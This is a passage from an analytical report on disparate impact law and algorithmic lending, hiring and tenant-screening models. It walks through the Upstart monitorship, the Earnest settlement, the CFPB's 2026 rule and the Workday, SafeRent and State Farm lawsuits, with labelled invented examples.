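| Defaulters approved | 100 white, 20 Black | 60 white, 60 Black |

Each model makes 300 mistakes, so each judges 85% of applicants correctly. Each approves 1,440 loans, of which 120 go bad. The lender would have little reason to prefer either, but model A's mistakes favour white applicants. Switching to model B does leave some people worse off, since it turns down 40 more white applicants who would have repaid, and 40 more Black borrowers default.

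Models can be about equally accurate yet make different predictions about the same applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. Two models that are each wrong about 15% of applicants can disagree about as many as 30% of them, because their errors can fall on different people. Many inputs in lending data also overlap. Missed card payments and a low credit score give a lender much the same information, so a developer can often drop one input and lose little accuracy.

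In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that developers should have to look for such models themselves. Normally the plaintiff must produce the alternative, which she can hardly do without the lender's data. The developer has that data and is already training many models. But the example above makes the search look easier than it is, because it sorts applicants by whether they would repay, which no lender knows in advance.

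### The dispute over education data

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more for credit if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, according to the last of the monitor's four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

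Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so it could not tell whether the changes had reduced any disparity.

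The monitor then looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that predict repayment solely or largely because they track a protected trait. It found none for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that did not appear to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The tests covered inputs one at a time, so they could not rule out a proxy formed by combining several.

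A model with no proxy features can still have a disparate impact, and Upstart's did.

### How the monitor measured approval and price

Upstart's model first predicted how likely each applicant was to default or to repay early, which costs a lender interest. It then calculated an interest rate, and finally approved or rejected the application. The banks that made the loans set their own limits on rates and amounts.

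To compare approvals, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, which for race was white applicants. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates that Upstart supplied, based on surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

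Interest rates needed another measure because they are not yes-or-no decisions. The monitor used the standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{group's average rate} - \text{comparison group's average rate}}{\text{standard deviation of all applicants' rates}}.$$

It treated a gap as practically significant if the approval ratio was below 0.90 or the SMD for interest rates was above 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a group could pay up to 1.8 points more on average without triggering a search.

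Relman Colfax said it chose 0.90 over the employment agencies' 0.80 partly because many lenders already used 0.90 internally. It also said a developer can adjust an automated credit model and predict the effect much more easily than an employer can with most hiring tests. Crossing the threshold obliged the monitor to search for a less discriminatory model, but was not itself a violation.

A threshold can also avoid ruling out good alternatives. In the monitor's example, a new model raises Black applicants' ratio from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers women's from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule that no group's ratio may fall would block the change, but Relman Colfax would have allowed it because women's ratio stays above 0.90. The weakness is that women's ratio could fall to 0.91 without the monitor objecting.

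In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90. The same was true in the first quarter of 2022, when Hispanic applicants also had a lower rate. The public reports omit many exact figures to protect Upstart's business information. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

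The monitor also found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced higher interest rates in the 2021 data, but every gap was below the 0.30 threshold and the monitor judged them too small to pursue. When the monitorship ended, Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) nonetheless said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

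A bank's maximum interest rate also affects whether a disparity appears in approvals or in prices. A bank with a low maximum rejects applicants the model considers risky, while a bank with a high maximum approves more of them at high rates. The monitor used a bank with the highest maximum rate on the platform, so the approval gap it measured was probably smaller than the gap at stricter banks.

### The search

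Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. The monitor's team trained many versions of the model, each with a different subset of Upstart's existing inputs, which did not include race, and adjusted the training settings for each. They then compared each version's accuracy and disparities with the existing model's.

They discarded most of the candidate models for being too inaccurate or no fairer. Two of the rest are worth comparing. Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score, on which a higher number means a less accurate model.

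| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan offer | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual return for banks and investors | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |

Neither model closed the gap by levelling down, because both would have approved more Black applicants and led to more loans overall.

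Relman Colfax preferred Model 2, although it apparently left Black applicants' ratio below 0.90. A developer told to reach 0.90 would have had to choose Model 4 and accept a much larger loss of accuracy. If the existing model had started at 0.91, the developer would have had no reason to look for Model 2. The third step of the legal test can therefore require less than a numerical target when improving the ratio would greatly reduce accuracy, and more when it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

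The profit figures are uncertain because they depend on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so any model that disagrees with it appears to lose money. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, the existing model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 came closest to the true number. The monitor also could not count profits from people whom Upstart had rejected but who would have repaid, because nobody had lent to them through the platform.

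Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished, so Relman Colfax never formally recommended Model 2. The firm asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on later versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how good an alternative model must be before a lender has to adopt it. The official commentary on the federal lending rules said at the time that a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". It did not specify how close two models had to be in performance.

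Invented numbers show the disagreement. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same five samples of borrowers.

| Sample | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 985 | 990 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1,020 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |

Upstart compared the models sample by sample. Here the alternative does worse on every sample, so Upstart would reject it. The monitor asked how much the existing model's own average might vary. That average is 1,000, with a standard error of about 11, so the alternative's average of 1,005 is well within the range the lender accepted when it adopted the existing model, and the monitor would treat the alternative as good enough.

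In the real tests, the standard error allowed a difference of 10 points, and Model 2 fell within it while Model 4 did not. Upstart argued that this allowance was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy too much for the banks and investors who fund its loans, because they are very sensitive to errors about risk.

Upstart was right that its method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's allowance also shrinks as the developer tests more, because it is based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. Relman Colfax acknowledged that the allowance would be nearer 5 points with the 15 or more samples that Upstart normally used. With 25 independent samples it would be about 4.5 points, and Model 2 would fail at 4.8, even though neither the model nor its borrowers had changed.

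However, a detectable difference may not matter. Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the existing model did, so its extra error must have come mostly from predicting early repayment. The monitor also experimented with a simplified version of Upstart's model, trained on loans made before December 2018. The fairer version was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans.

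That is useful evidence, but it covers only one quarter. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, which could have helped the fairer version on the 2019 loans. However, Upstart usually replaced its model only for a gain of at least 1 point, which suggests that it considered a 4.8-point difference worth having.

A better standard would consider how much the loss of accuracy would cost the business, and whether the business accepts similar losses for other reasons. Some lenders already do this. If they tolerate a 5% drop in a model's accuracy before rebuilding it, they accept the same drop in exchange for a smaller disparity. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative. Developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure,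 so almost any other model will score slightly worse on that measure.

This experience qualifies the claim that equally accurate, fairer models are common. Model 2 was equally accurate at predicting default, but less accurate when the measure also included early repayment.

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and testing before every model update. It also reported developing a more powerful search method, in which a second model looks for disparities and feeds them back into training. But because of the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older method, so the four-fifths rule still determined when Upstart would use the more powerful search. The monitor did not check the new method or Upstart's statement that its approach could substantially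 reduce disparities, so the reports do not establish that any applicant got a loan because of the search.

### How a lender could search and find nothing

A lender that finds no better model hasn't proved that none exists, and it may not have looked very hard. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible subsets, and 100 have about $10^{30}$, so every search leaves most of the possibilities untried. Relman Colfax searched one component of Upstart's model, concentrated on default rather than early repayment, and considered only inputs that Upstart already had. New information, such as a record of rent payments, might have produced a better alternative than Model 2. A lender acting in bad faith could narrow the search much further and still report that it had tested thousands of models.

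The choice of measure gives a lender even more control. Upstart would have found it harder to reject Model 2 if it had judged its model only on how well it predicted default. A lender could also report approval ratios from a bank that charges high rates and leave out the disparity in prices.

What a fairness test shows also depends on the comparison model. Under an earlier arrangement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, Upstart compared its results with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data and no machine learning, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*. A favourable result would show that Upstart's model improved on older methods, but not whether Upstart could have built a fairer model with the data it had.

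Finally, a reduction in disparity can disappear when the model is used on new applicants. The monitor found that Model 2's reduction was statistically significant in a sample of 100,000 applicants, so it was probably not the kind of chance result that makes D-hacking possible. But all of those applicants had applied in early 2021. The experiment with the 2019 loans tested whether accuracy held up over time, and the monitor did not report whether the smaller disparity did. Lenders should have to report whether both hold up, because otherwise they could adopt a fairer model that stops being fairer within a year.

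An outside monitor can guard against these problems by choosing the measures and running the search itself. Relman Colfax needed Upstart's cooperation, data and software to do this, and Upstart could still decline the firm's most important recommendation.

### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

While Relman Colfax and Upstart argued about a whole model, Massachusetts objected to a single input used by Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025 (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*).

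Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave each applicant points based on her college's cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's borrowers default, which the U.S. Department of Education publishes. Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and payment history, but 15% of borrowers from the first nurse's college default and 5% from the second's. The first nurse gets a lower score and may pay a higher interest rate because of other borrowers' defaults.

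According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in both approvals and loan terms. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

The risk was already known. In 2012, the CFPB studied student lenders' use of default rates by college, as Senator Warren's office noted in its review of lenders' use of education data.

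The settlement gives no approval rates or impact ratios, so outsiders can't judge how large the harm was. It also doesn't show whether the default rate was a proxy feature in the strict sense, which depends on whether the rate would still help predict repayment if the model included race. The rate might still help because, for example, graduates of some colleges earn less. The state's claim of disparate impact didn't depend on whether the rate was a proxy in this sense.

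Earnest agreed never to use cohort default rates or school rankings in its models again. It must also test its models every year and after significant changes, keep records of each model's inputs and results, and report to the state. The settlement sets no minimum ratio and does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory models.

The ban is easy to enforce, but other inputs could partly substitute for the forbidden ones. Earnest's models also used the type of degree, which the settlement does not prohibit. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to copy its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, those past decisions were the proxy target, and removing the college's default rate from the inputs would not have removed its influence on those decisions. Annual tests could catch either problem if they cover the model's results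 as well as its inputs.

Massachusetts also objected to decisions made by people, which a less discriminatory model would not have fixed. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations without recording why, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

### The federal lending rule of 2026

Massachusetts based part of its case on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The CFPB, which now writes the regulation, removed that statement on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) says instead that the Act does not recognize the effects test.

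The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. The lending law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. Title VII also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB reads these phrases as covering the effects of a practice, whatever its purpose, and finds nothing similar in the lending law. It acknowledges that a Senate committee, in a 1976 report, told courts and agencies that they could look at effects and cited *Griggs* as a guide, but it considers a committee report insufficient without support in the statute.

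Opponents pointed to *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate impact claims under a part of the Fair Housing Act covering property transactions, including home loans. That part also lacks such a phrase. The CFPB replied that it contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact liability, and that the lending law has no equivalent exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not account for the Senate report, which is unusually direct evidence of what Congress expected.

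The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have recognized such claims, with little discussion, and two have assumed without deciding that they exist. Since a 2024 decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a borrower could still ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. She should not expect the agency's help, because it has told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

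The CFPB also worried that disparate impact liability leads lenders to think about race and sex when they design their policies. The Upstart search supports this concern, because the monitor used estimates of applicants' race to choose between models. That does not settle whether the practice is objectionable. Model 2 did not use race as an input and would have applied the same formula to everyone.

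Supporters of the change told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone who will repay. Upstart's experience gives some reason to doubt this. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can keep turning away good borrowers without seeing the mistake in its records. Upstart's incentives also differed from those of its banks and investors. Model 2 would have brought Upstart more fees, while the banks and investors could expect lower profits.

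Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new rule doesn't affect housing law or state law, and that a lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait still commits intentional discrimination. Mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. That Act doesn't cover ordinary personal and student loans, which make up most of the loans at issue here, so their borrowers would have to bring such claims under state law or persuade a federal court that the CFPB is wrong.

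Massachusetts had prepared for part of this problem. It alleged that Earnest violated the federal Act and that using the default rate was itself an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot change.

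## Lawsuits over Workday, SafeRent and State Farm: what plaintiffs could measure

A state attorney general can demand a lender's records before accusing it of wrongdoing, but a person rejected by a company's software usually has only a rejection email. To calculate an impact ratio, she would need to know who else the software scored, how it scored them and which groups they belong to. The plaintiffs who sued Workday, SafeRent and State Farm had no such figures when they filed, so they had to persuade judges with other evidence.

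### One applicant and 100 rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to Judge Rita Lin's (2024) summary of his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and every application had failed. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing on contract for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

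Mobley's case relies partly on alleged proxy features. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, an all-male historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995, which together suggest his race, sex and age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he said people with depression and anxiety were likely to do worse on them.

Mobley also alleged that the software learned from employers' existing staff and so favoured people who resembled them. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. If he is right, the proxy target is resemblance to current employees, as it was at Pymetrics. His complaint says Workday's tools draw on Pymetrics' assessments.

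The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because, according to the law firm Proskauer, one man's experience did not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. That July, after Mobley added detail, Judge Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), relies on his "zero percent success rate" at the first screening, the alleged bias in the training data and the rejections sent in the middle of the night. She compared his record to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him.

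Comparing Mobley's results with the average offer rate on Workday's platform favors his case. According to the plaintiffs, employers made more than 27 million job offers on 356 million applications through the platform in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of his applications had that chance of success, independently of the others, 100 failures in a row would happen less than once in 2,000 times. If the chance were 2%, it would happen about 13% of the time. His applications also weren't independent, because employers were judging the same man on much the same résumé.

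Mobley's record also has no comparison group. A white 30-year-old with the same work history might have been rejected 100 times too. The overnight emails suggest that a computer sent the rejections, but they don't show which rule it applied. An employer's own requirement, such as a particular licence, could have led to the same email. These gaps did not end the case in 2024, because at that stage Mobley needed only a plausible claim.

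### The vendor as an agent

Workday's main defence was that it supplies software and makes no hiring decisions. Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview, whether a person or a program does the work.

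She distinguished this from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the software's maker isn't liable, because its product takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The employer could still face a disparate impact claim, but one employer may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern that would be obvious across all the vendor's customers.

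Lin dismissed the claims that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened candidates rather than finding them. This left the disparate impact claims, for which Mobley would eventually need figures about groups.

### One policy, many possible ratios

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected all of them. Workday had objected that employers choose whether to switch the features on, and that any effect would depend on each employer's existing staff. Lin answered that in nearly every large disparate impact case, some parts of an organisation show a smaller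 effect or none. The court could still decide for all the applicants together whether the system disadvantaged older applicants overall.

Lin also held that members of the group did not have to show they were qualified to seek a change in the software. Their injury was having to compete on unequal terms, much like Winnie Teal's injury when she failed Connecticut's test. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform during the period at issue, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not consider this a reason to withhold notice.

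The order left open what counts as a recommendation. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Calculating a selection rate requires deciding which labels count as being selected. With invented figures, the choice could settle whether the tool passes:

| Labels that count as a recommendation | Applicants under 40 | Applicants 40 and over | Impact ratio |
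|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 14% | 0.70 |
| Strong or good | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Strong, good or fair | 80% | 78% | 0.98 |

If recruiters open only the applications labelled strong, only the first row matters, but recruiters at another company may read everything except the low matches. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age or disability, so even a ratio of 0.70 would not fail an official test.

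Treating the system as one policy also makes it tempting to combine all the employers' data. Pooling hid failures at Pymetrics, but here it could make Workday's software look worse than it is. In this invented example, both employers' tools recommend younger and older applicants at the same rate:

| | Under 40 recommended | 40 and over recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
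| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Combined | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

The combined ratio is 0.67 only because more of the older applicants applied to the more selective employer. An expert can avoid this distortion by comparing applicants within each job, as Bommasani and colleagues did at Pymetrics. The expert needs records of each applicant's age, score and the job they applied for.

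### Who holds the data

The plaintiffs first asked Workday for the group membership of the people in the data it had used to test its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Yet in June 2026 Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Both statements could be true if, for example, Workday estimated people's race and sex from their names or ran its tests on other data.

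Outsiders can't check Workday's bias-testing data, because Judge Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday had said that its lawyers curated the data and that the tests were meant to provide legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that said it tests for bias. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to put their lawyers in charge of such tests to keep them privileged. A vendor that follows this advice can advertise that it tests for bias without letting plaintiffs see the results.

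Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday hosts the data, but under its contract, the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday release it under a court order, but Beeler did not consider that enough to give Workday control of the data. Meanwhile, some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out together.

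She did order Workday to produce reports on its workforce and records connected with its federal contracts, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The workforce reports count employees by race, sex and type of job but leave out the people Workday rejected, so plaintiffs can't calculate a selection rate from those reports alone.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame for the shortage of data. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, but by mid-January they had not subpoenaed any of them, and their motion for a class action was due that week. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months, and she postponed the motion's deadline.

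### The claims that survived in 2026

Workday argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin rejected the argument in a March 2026 ruling covered by HR Dive, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have sided with employers on this question, so the age claim could still fail on appeal even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity.

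On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's employment discrimination law, although some of them lived and had applied for jobs outside the state. They had alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct under a 2023 decision of the state's highest court. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove a separate case against each employer first.

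The same ruling allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to proceed. She alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery, as signs of illness. Lin decided only that Hughes could add these allegations, not that they were true. An impact ratio would be a poor test of them because employers rarely know which applicants have been ill, and because a tool could penalize long employment gaps while treating people with other disabilities the same as anyone else.

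Lin threw out a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either one.

### The motion for a class action

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. People have to opt in to the existing group for the age claim, but a class action generally includes everyone who fits the class definition.

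Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, along with a separate motion to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, none of which the court has ruled on. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

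The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it may be solvable. In 2025, Lin suggested using graduation year or length of work experience as a proxy for age to decide whom to notify. The plaintiffs could measure a disparity the same way, though they would misclassify people who went to college late and lose those who left out their graduation year. Older job seekers are often advised to leave it out, so the people missing from the data might differ from the rest.

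Causation is harder to prove. A ratio of 0.70 for interviews would not show that Workday's software caused the gap, because recruiters may have caused it, either after seeing the scores or before the employer started using the software. A ratio for the scores themselves would be better evidence.

The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the outcome was the same in both groups, with applicants either rejected or left without a reply. This weakens the inference that Lin accepted in 2024. Applying through Workday's platform does not mean that its AI scored the application, and fewer than one in five of these employers had enabled a challenged feature.

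But the comparison can't show that the features are harmless. Suppose employers without them interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while employers with them interview 10% and 6%. The impact ratio is 0.80 without the features and 0.60 with them. Yet older applicants would report rejection or silence 92% of the time without the features and 94% with them, a difference too small to detect reliably from a collection of personal accounts. Testing for harm also requires outcomes for younger applicants, preferably at the same employers before and after they enabled the features.

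Workday also disputes that there is a single policy. The motion challenges three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Lin included HiredScore's features in the age claim in July 2025 but left these objections for later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

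If she accepts the objection in part, the plaintiffs might still be able to pursue a separate class for each feature. That would arguably produce better evidence, since a disparity in Spotlight's scores does not show how Candidate Skills Match works.

### Finding the practice inside a model

The argument over a single policy comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires a plaintiff to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact. If she can show that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", she may challenge the whole process as one practice.

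For an employer that uses a diploma requirement, a written test and an interview, the rule is easy to apply. The plaintiff compares pass rates at each stage and challenges the one with the gap. A learned model might instead combine 300 features into a score, and several of them may carry the same information. In this invented example, a model recommends 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, and an expert retrains it without certain features:

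| Features removed | Gap in recommendation rates |
|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Postcode | 11 points |
| College | 12 points |
| Previous employer | 11 points |
| All three | 4 points |

Removing the three features one at a time makes each look unimportant, because the other two make up for it. Together, the three account for eight of the 12 points. A plaintiff who had to prove that each feature caused a disparity would lose, and she couldn't easily find the combination, because 300 features contain about 4.5 million sets of three.

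A vendor could reply that its model is easier to separate into parts than almost any human process, because a developer can rerun the model without any given feature, while nobody can rerun an interview without the interviewer's impression of the candidate's accent. The plaintiff can answer that the disparity may not divide neatly among the features, even if each can be removed. She also can't run these tests until the vendor gives her the model and data, which may not happen until years after she sues.

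A simpler answer is to treat the score itself as the practice. The employees in *Griggs* challenged whole intelligence tests and did not have to identify the questions that disadvantaged them. Lin similarly accepted the use of Workday's algorithmic screening tools as a specific practice in 2024. Justice Powell warned in *Teal* that an employer could avoid scrutiny by folding a test into one overall decision. But if that decision comes from a model whose score is recorded, the plaintiff can still challenge the score as a practice.

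Treating the whole score as the practice makes the next step harder for the plaintiff. The vendor can defend the score by showing that it predicts job performance, even if the features behind the disparity add almost nothing to the prediction. The plaintiff would then need to offer a model without those features as a less discriminatory alternative, so she would still have to examine how the original model works.

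Title VII's exception for inseparable processes doesn't extend to the age discrimination law. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court required workers bringing age claims to identify a specific practice, and let employers defend a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age. Treating the score as a single test therefore matters most for the age claim, which 15,000 people have joined.

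### SafeRent and the missing voucher

The plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent* had a simpler theory about what was wrong with the model. SafeRent sells landlords a score that is meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment using a government housing voucher that covers much of a low-income tenant's rent. The landlord's management company rejected her because of her score, although a previous landlord had confirmed that she paid on time.

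Louis and other plaintiffs sued in 2022. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and didn't account for vouchers. If a voucher covers $1,100 of a $1,500 monthly rent, the tenant owes $400, but a score that leaves out the voucher doesn't reflect the difference between her and someone with the same credit history who owes the full $1,500. Past debts are then a poor proxy for whether the landlord will get paid, much as medical cost was a poor proxy for the need for care.

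The plaintiffs lacked SafeRent's approval rates by race, so they used public figures showing that Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average and make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders. This evidence is indirect because landlords set their own minimum scores and SafeRent's formula was secret. But it explains why using credit scores and ignoring vouchers would be expected to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants. Mobley's 100 rejections in the Workday case did not link a specific input or omission to the outcome.

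In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent go ahead. The company had argued, as Workday did, that its customers made the decisions. Massachusetts law also forbids discrimination against people because they use housing vouchers. For a claim under that law, the plaintiffs could compare voucher holders with other applicants without knowing anyone's race.

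The parties settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, roughly half for the tenants and half for their lawyers' fees and costs. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants who use vouchers, unless an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the scoring model.

These terms address the fault more directly than a target of 0.80 would have. SafeRent could have met that target by telling landlords to lower their minimum scores, while still ranking voucher holders by debts that hardly affected their rent. The settlement removes the score where it is least informative. But landlords can still read an applicant's credit report, and those who reject people with old debts will reject many of the same tenants.

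### A survey in place of claims records

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in 2022 over its handling of insurance claims. She alleged that the insurer used algorithms to flag potentially fraudulent or complicated claims, and that the algorithms subjected Black customers to more delay and scrutiny. She did not have the State Farm records that could test this, so her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 Midwestern homeowners with State Farm policies. In the survey, Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white ones to have to submit extra paperwork, and more likely to need at least three conversations with the company's staff before it approved their claim.

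This is closer to an outcome test than anything Mobley had, since it compares two groups of customers at the same company. But only about 150 of the homeowners were Black, so the estimated share of them who had to submit paperwork could easily be off by eight percentage points. Respondents also had to rely on memory. More importantly, they couldn't know whether software had flagged their claims or an adjuster had simply asked for more documents.

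The four-fifths ratio doesn't fit the alleged harm well. State Farm may eventually pay the same share of claims to both groups, which would give a ratio of 1.00, even if one group waits longer for payment. A better measure would compare waiting times for similar claims, as Relman Colfax compared average interest rates at Upstart.

In September 2023, Judge Franklin Valderrama allowed Huskey's claim that State Farm had discriminated in the terms of its insurance, but dismissed her other housing law claims. He found it plausible that the algorithms had caused the disparities in the survey. The case moved to the exchange of evidence and had not reached a judgment on the merits by early 2025.

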